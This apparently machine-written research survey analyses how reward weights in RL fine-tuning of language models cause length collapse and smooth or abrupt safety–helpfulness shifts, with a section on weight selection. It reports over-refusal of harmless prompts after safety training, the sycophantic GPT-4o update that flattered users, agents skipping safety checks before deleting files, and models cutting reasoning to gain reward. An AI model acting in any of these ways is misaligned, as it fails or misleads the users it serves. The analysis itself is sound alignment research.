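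The results weakly suggest that the printed formula is right. At steps 200, 400 and 600, the runs with larger b had longer responses, and the run at 0.10 was the last to collapse. Rewarding longer wrong answers would have this effect, and penalizing them should do the opposite. There was only one run at each weight, so the pattern could also be chance.

Two other methods that collapsed in the study raise the same difficulty. As printed, GRPO-LEAD gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, and ReCut gives it −1 divided by its length, which again favors longer wrong answers. Lee and colleagues count both as evidence against penalizing the length of wrong answers. The mechanism will remain unsettled until someone runs the experiment with each sign of the length term.

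Dividing by the group's own standard deviation keeps every advantage below 4 in a group of 16, so advantages do not grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge.

A weight can also cancel in groups where every answer is right, even when wrong answers have no length term. If a model gets a question right 98% of the time, about 72% of groups of 16 are entirely correct, and in those groups the brevity bonus has its full effect whatever its weight. All five runs in the table had this pressure, so it could explain why one collapsed at b = 0. Ling and colleagues stopped using GRPO for this reason, after their model's answers shrank very quickly and became less accurate.

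### Sweet spots and sudden drops

Penalizing wrong answers for length doesn't always lead to collapse. In *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) also used GRPO and applied a penalty of 0.1 × length/4,096 to both right and wrong answers. Their 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 80.4% on MATH500, compared with 80.6% before training, while its responses shrank from 5,770 tokens to 1,105. Training without the penalty gave 77.2% accuracy and 1,929-token responses.

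Whether a length penalty can shorten a model's output without lowering accuracy may depend on when training stops. Tan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO-LEAD and found slightly higher accuracy with 15% fewer tokens. They made one pass through the data, roughly 310 steps, and picked a checkpoint that balanced accuracy and length. In the experiments of Lee and colleagues, GRPO-LEAD was still at 88.8% after 200 steps but had fallen to 55.8% by step 1,200.

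Ling and colleagues ran one of the most detailed sweeps. The reward was 1 plus a weight divided by the square root of the answer's length for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one. They used an algorithm that does not divide by the standard deviation, trained only on grade-school problems, and averaged three runs at each weight. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model.

| Weight on brevity | MATH500 accuracy | MATH500 tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy |
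|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 91.2% | 2,015 | 55.0% |
| 2 | 90.0% | 1,977 | 53.7% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 1,744 | 55.7% |
| 4 | 91.3% | 1,906 | 55.7% |
| 5 | 89.0% | 2,009 | 54.0% |
| 8 | 88.5% | 1,362 | 50.7% |
| 10 | 78.9% | 816 | 42.3% |

The drop between 8 and 10 can't come from normalization or from a length term on wrong answers, because this method has neither. It could be a steep part of the trade-off, or one of the three runs at 10 could have collapsed and pulled down the average.

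On grade-school problems like those in training, the model trained with a weight of 10 scores about 1.64 under its own reward, calculated from average lengths. The model trained with a weight of 8 would score about 1.70 under that same reward, so the runs at 10 probably missed the best policy. The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no such abrupt change, and its MATH500 accuracy declined unevenly from 83.2% at a weight of 1 to 74.6% at 30.

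The effect of a length penalty also depends on the training questions. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (Arora and Zanette, 2025) tested penalty weights of 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 on the same two starting models and found a gradual trade-off, with up to 50% fewer tokens at the original accuracy on the training set. When Ling and colleagues repeated the method with only grade-school problems, accuracy on harder problems dropped sharply at a weight of 0.4. Short answers are enough for easy questions, so training only on them does not reward the longer reasoning that hard questions need. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) also found gradual changes at weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Accuracy on MATH500 peaked at 0.3, while accuracy on the harder AIME 2025 problems declined from 24.9% to 23.1%.

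A collapse can even lower the reward that the model is training on. Dai, Liu and Si (2025), in *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning*, penalized only correct answers, by up to 0.2 points, based on their length relative to other correct answers in the group. Accuracy began to fall after 40 steps. By the end, Qwen3-8B used 10% as many tokens as it had originally, and its average accuracy on five tests had dropped from 81.9% to 68.5%. On AIME 2024, it fell from 74.1% to 32.1%.

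Because the penalty compares each answer with its own group, shortening every answer leaves the average penalty at about 0.1. The average reward is therefore roughly 0.9 times accuracy, which this collapse reduced from about 0.74 to 0.62. But a single correct response still gets about 5% more reward if it is one standard deviation shorter than average, so shortening it raises its expected reward even if a correct answer becomes almost 5% less likely. Once the whole group is shorter, a response can gain again by being shorter than the new average. Many such reductions can ruin the model, even though each one looks worthwhile.

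Responses can also become very short without a length penalty. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), a model trained with plain GRPO to answer questions about audio shortened its responses to almost nothing, because it could earn the reward for a correct answer without reasoning first. A team that sees short responses therefore needs a control trained without the penalty to tell whether the penalty caused them.

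### Penalties that adjust during training

Many fixes reduce the penalty on hard questions. Dai and colleagues penalize length only on the 20% of questions in each batch that the model gets right most often. Qwen3-8B then averaged 83.4% accuracy with 47% fewer tokens, and its accuracy held through 100 training steps. With the ordinary penalty, the model had reached 81.9% with 45% fewer tokens before its accuracy collapsed, so much of the benefit is that developers no longer have to stop training at the right moment.

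Feng and colleagues instead set the penalty for each question to

$$1-\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\,\hat p\right)$$

where p̂ is the share of sampled answers that are correct. The penalty is 0 if none are, 0.29 if half are and 1 if all are. Early in training, they also begin each response with working from the starting model, so that the penalty can't remove the first steps of a solution. With both measures, a 7-billion-parameter model used 56% fewer tokens, and its average accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. Without the adjustment for difficulty, its MATH500 accuracy was 80.2% instead of 93.1%. This method penalizes wrong answers for length too, except when the whole group is wrong, so such a penalty need not be fatal.

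*Just Enough Thinking* (2025) also scales the penalty by how often the model solves a question. Of the methods it compares, a fixed penalty on correct answers was the least efficient on hard benchmarks. *Step-GRPO* (2026) measures length relative to the group and kept accuracy near 82% while responses shrank from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000. A fixed penalty cut accuracy to about 74%. A relative penalty can still fail, however, as the first one Dai and colleagues tested did.

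Another approach prevents the penalty from making a correct answer less likely. Tan and colleagues adjust the advantages after normalization so that all correct answers, and only those, have positive advantages. Together with a difficulty-based penalty and a smaller reward for redundant steps, this cut the length of a 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 39% and raised its average accuracy from 69.3% to 71.1%.

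*SmartThinker* (2026) gets a similar guarantee by capping the weight on length in proportion to the share of wrong answers in the group. In a group with no wrong answers the cap is zero, because advantages add up to zero and any length penalty would push some correct answers below the average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) runs into the same problem when 15 of 16 answers are correct, and it filters out such groups. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) adds no length reward and only reduces the positive advantages of long responses. In a 35-billion-parameter model, this shortened outputs substantially while the reward curve stayed similar.

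Better optimization may reduce the need for complex penalties. With the improved training recipe in *DLER* (2025), the simplest penalty, which gives no reward to any response over a length limit, was competitive with or better than more complex ones.

The weight can also respond to accuracy directly. *Thinking Fast and Right* (2025) raises the penalty while the model stays above a reference accuracy and lowers it when accuracy drops. Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, similarly adjusts its weight, but rewards brevity only in correct answers. The weight starts at 0.02. After a warm-up, it grows by 2% per update while accuracy holds and shrinks by 5% per update when accuracy has dropped by more than 2 percentage points over 100 steps. At 2% growth per update, the weight could reach its ceiling of 0.5 in about 160 updates, so protecting accuracy depends on detecting a decline before the weight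 grows too large.

ACOER also measures length against a budget that shrinks as correct answers get shorter. Lee and colleagues say this moderates the pressure to shorten answers, but under their formula a smaller budget increases the reward for each token saved. Any stability therefore more likely comes from the accuracy check.

After 1,200 steps, ACOER scored 88.4% on MATH-500 with 62% fewer tokens than the starting model, and it matched the starting model's 55.3% on OlympiadBench with 46% fewer. On the hardest of MATH-500's five difficulty levels, accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6%. These figures come from one run of one small model. Training with a fixed weight and b = 0 also avoided collapse in one run but collapsed in the next, so it would take repeated runs to show that ACOER prevents collapse.

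## Do safety and helpfulness trade off smoothly or in jumps?

Most researchers who have varied a safety weight describe a gradual trade-off. The abrupt changes they report look more like training failures than like a model switching between refusing and complying at a critical weight. But many of them tested only a few weights, and they usually report averages over many prompts. An average can change smoothly even if the model switches abruptly on every prompt, because the switches can happen at different weights for different prompts.

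### Early evidence

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes early models that gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. If a user expressed any displeasure, the models recommended therapy. The researchers concluded that they had optimized too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. A flat refusal is easy to learn and scores very well on harmlessness. Crowdworkers had also picked the more harmful of two responses, so the data didn't show the models a better way to reply. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Changing that share works like changing a reward weight, but the researchers don't report how the models behaved across a range of shares.

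The researchers trained reward models on mixes of helpfulness and harmlessness data, raising the share of harmlessness data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 points. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other. For the larger models, average accuracy changed steeply near both ends and was flatter in between, so a small share of either kind was enough to get most of the gain in accuracy. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones and can apply a different standard to each. But a reward model only scores responses, so the sweep can't show whether the behavior of a chatbot trained on those scores would change abruptly.

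In *Safe RLHF*, researchers trained seven versions of Alpaca-7B on helpfulness minus ν times a harm score, with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. Safety therefore received 1%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 83%, 91% or 99% of the total weight. GPT-4 then compared each model's responses with those of the starting model. At the two lowest values of ν, the models gained helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and at the three highest they did the opposite. At 1 and 2, the models improved on both, but by less than under the paper's own method, which adjusts the weight during training.

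The intermediate results count against a single jump from one extreme to the other, but there are only two of them, and the paper shows the win rates only on a plot. A model could also get intermediate results by refusing half the prompts and answering the rest in full.

### Five weights on four models

In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more recent sweep with direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains directly on pairs of responses, without a reward model, to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other. The dataset, BeaverTails, has separate labels for which response is more helpful and which is more harmless.

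The researchers trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B with helpfulness weights of 0.2, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8. They compared a plain weighted sum of the two DPO losses with their own method, RACO, which adjusts each update when the two goals conflict. Two judge models scored the responses for helpfulness and harmlessness.

The paper plots the average scores as curves through the five points but doesn't print the numbers, so the distance between neighboring points is hard to judge. According to Chen and colleagues, the other methods tended to gain harmlessness at high safety weights by giving up a lot of helpfulness, while RACO kept much more of its helpfulness. The paper does print win rates. At a helpfulness weight of 0.8, for example, GPT-5.1 preferred RACO to its rivals in 53% to 77% of comparisons. But these rates compare different methods at the same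 weight, so they don't measure how much behavior changed between weights.

Steps of 0.15 may also be too large to catch a switch. Suppose one response in a pair is more helpful and the other is more harmless, and the reference policy gives them equal probability. The weighted sum of DPO losses is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(\text{helpful response})}{\pi(\text{harmless response})} = \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

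With β = 0.1, a common default, the helpful response gets 0.2% of the pair's probability at w = 0.35, 50% at 0.5 and 99.8% at 0.65. Its share rises from 10% to 90% between w = 0.445 and w = 0.555. So four of the five weights would give one response almost all of the probability, and only the middle weight would produce a mixture of the two.

This is the optimum for a single pair whose labels conflict, and real training may stop well short of it. It also doesn't apply to pairs in which the same response is preferred on both goals. In the team's separate experiment on summaries, 60% of the pairs conflicted fully. Training models at a few more weights between 0.4 and 0.6 would show whether they follow the formula.

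### A safety penalty that stops working

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with a reward that subtracts a safety penalty of C points for any unsafe response, setting C to 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 45 and 50. They measured the average helpfulness score and the share of harmless responses on about 3,000 test prompts. With a small C, helpfulness stayed high but harmlessness barely improved. The best balance came at C = 30, and results dropped from C = 40 onward. These scores, too, appear only on a plot.

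The best policy should hardly change anywhere in this range, so the drop probably doesn't mark a critical weight. If nine out of ten people find the unsafe response more helpful, the paper's preference model scores it higher by log 9, or about 2.2 points. A penalty of 5 already outweighs that. The researchers had also edited the data before training. They swapped the labels when only the preferred response was unsafe, and dropped the pair when both were. The model would therefore learn to prefer safe responses even without a penalty.

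So the drop probably comes from the training process. The method gives extra influence to pairs in which a safe response beats an unsafe one. At the start of training, such a pair counts about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,e^{(1+\lambda)C}$$

times as much as a pair whose responses are equally safe, where λ is a second setting that controls the emphasis. With λ = 0.2, as in this sweep, the factor is about 200 at C = 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁵ at C = 30. Nguyen and colleagues themselves warn that a large C makes the gradients unstable.

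With C held at 30, results declined gradually as λ increased to 0.5, then both helpfulness and harmlessness collapsed at 0.6. According to the paper's theorem, λ has no effect on the best policy, so this collapse must come from training or the limits of the network.

The two drops may have the same cause, a numerical overflow during training. Both begin where (1 + λ)C reaches 48, and the model trained at 45 was still usable. The training runs capped the size of the gradients, which normally involves squaring them. The square of a pair's influence is too large for standard 32-bit arithmetic at 48 but still fits at 45. Other factors affect the gradients too, so this could be a coincidence. Repeating the runs at higher precision would be a quick check, since each takes about 20 minutes on one GPU.

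### Other reports of abrupt change

*When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) gives the closest description of a flip between refusing and complying, in a model that handles images and text. The model's reward adds w_s points for a safe answer and subtracts w_o points for refusing a harmless request. In early experiments with w_s and w_o nearly equal, the model oscillated between refusing too much and complying unsafely.

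A simple calculation suggests why. If a request has probability q of being harmful, and we ignore the separate reward for helpfulness, refusing is better when

$$q > \frac{w_o}{w_s+w_o}$$

With equal weights, the cutoff is 50%, so refusing and complying are tied on exactly the requests the model can't classify. Small changes during training could push it either way. But an oscillation during training at one setting doesn't show how behavior changes as the weights vary, and the paper gives no refusal rates for these experiments.

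*TherapyGym* (2026) trained therapy chatbots with safety penalties of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. The rate of safety violations was 0.43 without a penalty and 0.13 with a penalty of 0.1. But doubling the penalty to 0.2 frequently destabilized training, as did raising it to 1. The paper connects this instability to the total reward turning negative early on. However, GRPO subtracts the group's average, so a negative reward shouldn't matter by itself, and the cause is unclear.

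In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), many responses to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe when the penalty varied between 3 and 10 during training. With the penalty fixed at 30, every response was safe, but many lost much of their helpfulness score. The results include no fixed penalty in between, so they don't show whether this large change happens gradually.

*Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (Erdogan, 2026) uses the word "discontinuously", but about weights applied after training. Erdogan trained one model for helpfulness and another for verbosity, without changing any reward weight during training, then added their parameter changes to the original model in various proportions. Some combinations changed abruptly or lost much of their helpfulness when the verbosity change was multiplied by as much as 5.

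A safety weight can also have almost no effect. Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, trained agents on harmless requests that occasionally hide a danger, such as deleting files that the user still needs. The agent can check first, which slightly lowers its reward, or act directly. When the researchers multiplied the negative rewards by 4 or 8 under GRPO, most of the dangerous episodes still ended in a violation, and the agents still rarely checked.

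Group normalization explains much of this. Suppose that in a group of eight attempts, seven act directly without causing harm and earn 1 point each, while one checks first and earns 0.9. The check gets an advantage of −2.65, even though it earned only 0.1 points less. If one of the direct attempts instead causes harm and earns −1, the check's advantage is 0.25. Making the penalty eight times as large raises that only to 0.35. Because harm is rare, most groups contain none, and in those groups training discourages the check just as strongly whatever the size of the penalty.

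### A straight line through many agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) seems to offer strong evidence for a smooth trade-off. Plaut used DPO to train four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks with simulated tools. The training goal was safety, helpfulness, one followed by the other in either order, or the average of both. Separate evaluator models scored the agents from 0 to 3 on each goal. The changes in safety and helpfulness fell near a single downward-sloping line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77).

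But Plaut did not vary a reward weight. The points differ in training goal, training order and β, so they can't show how fast an agent moves along the line as a weight changes. Each point is also an average over many tasks, two evaluators and three random splits of the data.

As with the coin toss between A and C, mixing two extreme behaviors would produce a straight line. According to Plaut, a total refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, while carrying out a task unsafely scores 0 or 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. An agent that refused some tasks and carried out the others unsafely would have average scores between these two extremes.

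At least some of the training produced a better response than refusal. When a user asked Qwen 2.5 7B to increase a patient's metformin dose without saying by how much, the model originally guessed a number. After safety training, it asked the user for the amount, which scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. We would learn much more from counting how often each type of behavior occurred than from the line.

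A concave region in the Pareto front can't explain the missing compromise either. An agent that first gathers information and then acts safely typically scores 3 on both goals, so it is the best choice at any positive weights. The training data included responses from agents that did well on both goals, such as GPT-5.1, which averaged 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety under one evaluator. Yet training on the average of the two goals only produced another point on the same line. Plaut notes that this combined goal had fewer usable pairs, which may partly explain the result.

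The order of training also mattered. When helpfulness training followed safety training, 84% of the safety gain remained, but in the reverse order only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain remained. A researcher who started every run from a safety-trained model might therefore find that raising the weight on helpfulness has little effect, even if other policies would score higher. But Plaut can't rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective.

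### A smooth average of sudden switches

Because each prompt can have its own critical weight, an average over prompts can hide the flips. Suppose 100 borderline prompts have critical weights spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7. Raising w, the weight on helpfulness, from 0.50 to 0.54 makes the chatbot comply with ten more prompts and leaves the other 90 unchanged, so average compliance rises in a straight line. A KL penalty spreads each flip over a small range of w, but the average looks much the same.

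If the critical weights all lie between 0.49 and 0.51, the average flips too. The table shows what a researcher would see at the five weights Chen and colleagues used and at two others.

| Weight on helpfulness (w) | Compliance, critical weights from 0.3 to 0.7 | Compliance, critical weights from 0.49 to 0.51 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.35 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
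| 0.55 | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.65 | 87.5% | 100% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 100% |

A researcher could investigate what produces a smooth average by sampling perhaps 20 responses to each prompt at each reward weight. If the chatbot switches between answering and refusing at a different weight for each prompt, it will refuse nearly all 20 times on some prompts and never on others. If it refuses at random, most prompts will get a mixture of refusals and full answers. If it balances safety and helpfulness within each response, the individual responses will be moderate.

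Following the same prompts from one weight to the next also helps distinguish spread-out critical weights from clustered ones. In both cases, the chatbot refuses half the prompts at w = 0.5. But between 0.5 and 0.55, it changes its behavior on 12 or 13 prompts if the critical weights are spread out and on 50 if they are clustered.

Different kinds of prompts react differently to the same training. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on adversarial prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks rose from 20–22% to 74–84%, while refusals of plain harmless prompts rose from 4.5% to 32–36%. These figures come from before and after fine-tuning, not from a weight sweep, but they suggest that prompts resembling attacks would have different critical weights from ordinary ones, so the mix of test prompts can affect how smooth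 a sweep looks.

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, also found a large difference between prompt types. On prompts about safety, over 30% of responses got the lowest of five helpfulness scores, while the model did well on ordinary prompts. Training only on safety gave 90.4% harmless responses and a 35.9% win rate for helpfulness. Training only on helpfulness gave 30.0% harmless responses and a 68.3% win rate. These two models are the endpoints of a possible sweep over reward weights, but we can't tell from them alone whether the tradeoff is smooth or abrupt.

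Of the published results, the plots of individual responses in *Safe RLHF* come closest to answering the question. There is one plot for the starting model and one for each of three rounds of training, and each dot shows a response's helpfulness and harm scores. The starting model's responses were split almost evenly between the safe and unsafe sides. But the plots don't cover the seven fixed weights, and seeing which responses switched sides would require matching the dots by prompt.

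Someone could do this with the models from the RACO experiments. Chen and colleagues have released their code and the models they judged safe to publish, but withheld the others to prevent misuse. The withheld models may include the ones that comply most readily, so a complete comparison might require retraining them.

### Measurements that can hide a jump

A strict limit on how far a model can move from its starting point can make a large switch look small. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) varied the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness for Alpaca-7B but held the KL divergence from the starting model at 0.1 instead of fixing β. If a model can only refuse or comply and starts out complying half the time, this limit keeps its compliance between 28% and 72%. If it starts out complying 1% of the time, its compliance can't exceed about 8%.

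Fixing the divergence also removes the smoothing that a fixed β provides. In the two-response example, the best policy uses all the divergence allowed at every weight, however small the difference in reward. It complies 28% of the time just below the critical weight and 72% just above it, which is a true jump, but the limit keeps it to 44 percentage points. With many prompts, most of the allowed divergence could also be concentrated on a few of them. Going from 50% to 100% compliance on a prompt takes 0.69 nats of divergence, so an average limit of 0.1 nats would allow a complete switch on about one prompt in seven.

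To look for a jump, a researcher would want to repeat the sweep of reward weights with a weaker penalty. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) notes that a weaker penalty lets the model concentrate on the highest-scoring responses. If behavior still changes gradually, the penalty is less likely to be the cause of the smoothness.

Whether a jump is visible also depends on the score. The share of harmless responses in *BSO* counts a flat refusal and a careful, useful answer as equally harmless, so a switch from one to the other would not change it. The average helpfulness score should change, but if the reward model scores a polite refusal nearly as high as a useful answer, a complete change of behavior will look like a small step.

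*Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) tested LLaVA-NeXT-7B, a model that handles images and text, after two kinds of safety training. On one set of harmless prompts, the model refused 17% before training, 27% after training with an existing method, and 13% after training with the paper's own method. Both methods made the model more resistant to attacks, so the attack results alone would not have shown that the existing method also made it refuse more harmless prompts.

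Counting many items can smooth a result just as averaging over prompts can. *SafeCRS* (2026) varied the safety weight for a movie recommender built on Llama-3.1-8B and describes the trade-off between safety and relevance as smooth. Each movie is either on the list or not, but the number of unsafe recommendations could still fall gradually if movies dropped out at different weights.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

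On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. ChatGPT flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published an explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, in May.

According to that account, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used memory, and included fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thought that in combination they might have made the model sycophantic. It believed the changes had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable responses, which probably made the problem worse.

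Adding user ratings to the reward with a small weight could flip which answer scores higher. Suppose a candid answer beats a flattering one by 0.2 points on the original reward, while the flattering answer wins by 1 point on user ratings. The flattering answer then has the higher total only if the ratings get a weight above 0.2. If all prompts had similar gaps, raising the weight from 0.15 to 0.25 could change most of the model's answers.

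OpenAI's account is equally consistent with a sudden jump in flattery and a gradual increase. It compares the model only before and after the update, and two points are not enough to distinguish a step from a straight line. OpenAI did not publish the reward weights, so nobody outside the company can tell whether they changed only slightly. Several other things changed at the same time, and any of them could have contributed to the flattery.

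The speed of the public reaction isn't evidence of a flip either, because users received the whole update at once. Even a model that had become more flattering in proportion to the new weight would have seemed to change overnight. OpenAI's offline tests and its trials with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off. None of the tests the company used to decide on a release specifically measured sycophancy.

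To find out whether the update crossed a critical weight, OpenAI would have to retrain the model with the user-rating reward at, for example, 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% of its released weight, keeping everything else the same. It could then measure, prompt by prompt, how often each version endorses a user's false claim or bad plan. If most of the change fell between two neighboring weights, more runs between them would show how narrow the range was, and repeated runs would show whether the change always happened at the same weight.

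## How can weights be chosen so that a small error does not flip behavior?

A small error in a weight does no harm where behavior hardly depends on that weight, so a developer needs to know where behavior changes quickly before choosing one. Runs at evenly spaced weights are a poor way to find out, because most of them may fall where behavior hardly changes.

### Finding the flip

*SURF* describes a procedure that concentrates training runs at the weights where outcomes change fastest. The developer first trains models at evenly spaced weights, plots their results on the two goals, and measures the distance between neighboring points. Adding up these distances gives a curve of cumulative distance against weight. The next round trains models at the weights where this curve reaches equal fractions of the total distance, and the results improve the curve for the round after that.

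The chatbot that either complies or refuses is a simple test case. With β = 0.05 and a reference policy that complies 1% of the time, the switch between the two behaviors is centered at w = 0.615. The table shows what the developer would find in two rounds by joining the points on the curve with straight lines.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Run 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
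| First round: w | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Second round: w | 0 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 1 |
| Compliance | 0% | 1.5% | 45% | 93% | 99.3% | 100% |

After the first round, the developer knows only that the change happens between 0.4 and 0.8, but the second round shows that most of it lies between 0.51 and 0.68. In its language-model test, *SURF* moved the estimated curve only 30% of the way toward each new measurement, so that one noisy run could not shift all the weights. On a version of Deep Sea Treasure, 16 evenly spaced weights made the largest gap between outcomes 17 times the smallest. After 30 rounds of adjustment, it was 1.5 times the smallest.

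The procedure is meant for covering a front evenly, and its convergence proof assumes that outcomes change smoothly with the weight. At a true jump, the four inner runs would all fall in the interval containing the jump and divide it into five parts. An interval of 0.2 would shrink to 0.04 in one round and 0.008 in the next, but no run would produce behavior between the two extremes. The developer can use the KL penalty to decide when to stop looking. At β = 0.05, this chatbot's best policy can change its compliance by at most 8 percentage points over a range of 0.008. If two runs that close together differ by much more, the cause must be the training process or the network's limits.

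A large difference between models trained at two neighboring weights can also be due to chance. In the length-penalty experiments of Lee and colleagues, two runs with identical weights finished at 84% and 60% accuracy. A developer who suspects a flip should therefore train several new models on each side of it, without counting the runs that first suggested it. Suppose half of all runs collapsed regardless of the weight. With three runs on each side, every run on the expected side and none on the other would still collapse once in 64 attempts. With five on each side, this would happen once in 1,024 attempts.

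Measuring behavior also adds noise. A refusal rate near 50%, measured on 64 prompts (the batch size in *SURF*'s evaluation), has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. Using the same prompts at every weight removes some of this noise and lets the developer compare responses to each prompt across weights.

The last check is to approach the suspected critical weight from both sides. If behavior flips between w = 0.45 and w = 0.55, the developer can continue training the models from those two weights at w = 0.5, with the original reference policy and the same β. If the models then behave alike, the starting point doesn't matter there. If they still behave differently, at least one is stuck, and comparing their average reward minus the KL penalty shows which is better. *SURF* starts each run from the model that held the same place in the previous round. Hysteresis could therefore affect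 its results, so it is worth checking the final choice with at least one run from the other side.

### When the rewards change scale

A developer can cross a critical weight without touching the weights. Suppose a full answer beats a refusal by some number of points on helpfulness, and the refusal wins by some number of points on safety. Ignoring the KL penalty, the critical weight on helpfulness is

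$$w^* = \frac{\text{safety gap}}{\text{helpfulness gap}+\text{safety gap}}$$

If both gaps are 1 point, the critical weight is 0.5, and a chatbot trained at w = 0.45 refuses. If the developer then retrains the helpfulness reward model and the helpfulness gap grows to 1.5, the critical weight falls to 0.4, and the next chatbot trained at w = 0.45 gives the full answer.

If the new reward model had simply multiplied every helpfulness score by 1.5, the developer could undo the change by lowering w to 0.353 and raising β by a factor of 1.18 to match the larger total reward. But retraining usually changes the gaps by different amounts on different prompts, and then no single new weight restores the old behavior. As a precaution that takes little compute, the developer can store a refusal and a full answer for each of several hundred borderline prompts, score them with the old and new reward models,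 and compute how far each prompt's critical weight has moved. The covariance forecasts that Wang and colleagues tested serve a similar purpose for gradual changes.

Some algorithms rescale the rewards automatically during training. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) divides each goal's total reward by the difference between the lowest and highest totals seen so far. This makes the weights independent of the original units, but a single extreme result that doubles the difference halves that goal's influence.

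These errors determine how much margin a weight needs. If two gaps are equal but the developer knows their ratio only to within 10%, the critical weight could be anywhere from about 0.476 to 0.526. The KL penalty also spreads the switch over a range of weights around its midpoint. At β = 0.05, the weight has to be 0.17 below the midpoint before the chatbot gives the full answer less than once in a thousand tries. If prompts have critical weights spread over the whole range, no weight has that much margin on all of them.

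### Lowering a penalty until the model is useful

A natural way to play safe is to begin with a safety penalty so large that the model does nothing, then lower it until the model becomes useful. The example with policies A, B and C shows how this can fail. Let the first goal be helpfulness and the second safety, and let harm be 10 minus the safety score. With a penalty of λ per point of harm, the scores are:

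| Policy | Helpfulness | Harm | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| C (refuses) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B (compromise) | 4 | 6 | 4 − 6λ |
| A (answers fully) | 10 | 10 | 10 − 10λ |

As λ falls, C stays best until λ = 1, when A overtakes it. B does not overtake C until λ = 0.67, and by then A is well ahead of both, so the first useful policy to become best is also the most harmful.

In general, as λ falls, the first policy to overtake doing nothing is the one with the most helpfulness per point of harm. This ratio is 1 for A and 0.67 for B, so A overtakes first. The rule works only if some acceptable policy has a higher ratio than every harmful policy, and a developer can't check this just by lowering λ carefully.

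Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, discussed the same rule for a very powerful AI. Their AI maximizes u − μR, where u measures success at its task and R measures how much the world differs from one in which nobody had switched the AI on. They suggest starting with a very large μ and reducing it until the AI achieves something, but they don't consider this especially safe, partly because nobody knows how fast to reduce μ. A million steps might have no effect, and the next might skip the safe range. For example, if B scored 5.1 on both goals, it would be best only for λ between 0.96 and 1.04, so a step from 1.05 to 0.95 would miss it.

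A more basic problem, according to Armstrong and Levinstein, is that there may be no safe range of weights. Even news that the AI had acted might affect economic policy or the future of AI development, so the AI might have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact. The dent in the trade-off curve leads to the same choice for a different reason, since an acceptable compromise exists but no weight makes it score highest.

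They also recommend capping u at a level that isn't too hard to reach, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge success. This can remove a dent. For example, if helpfulness above 5 points earns no reward, A's ratio drops to 0.5 while B's stays at 0.67. As λ is lowered, B then becomes the best option at 0.67 and remains so until λ reaches 0.25.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, tested a penalty of this kind in small grid worlds. They gave the agent a set of randomly generated rewards besides its main one. For each action, they compared the agent's ability to earn each random reward after taking the action and after doing nothing. The penalty is λ times the total change, divided by the agent's total ability to earn those rewards. An agent that breaks something or traps itself loses many options, so the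 penalty can discourage side effects that nobody listed.

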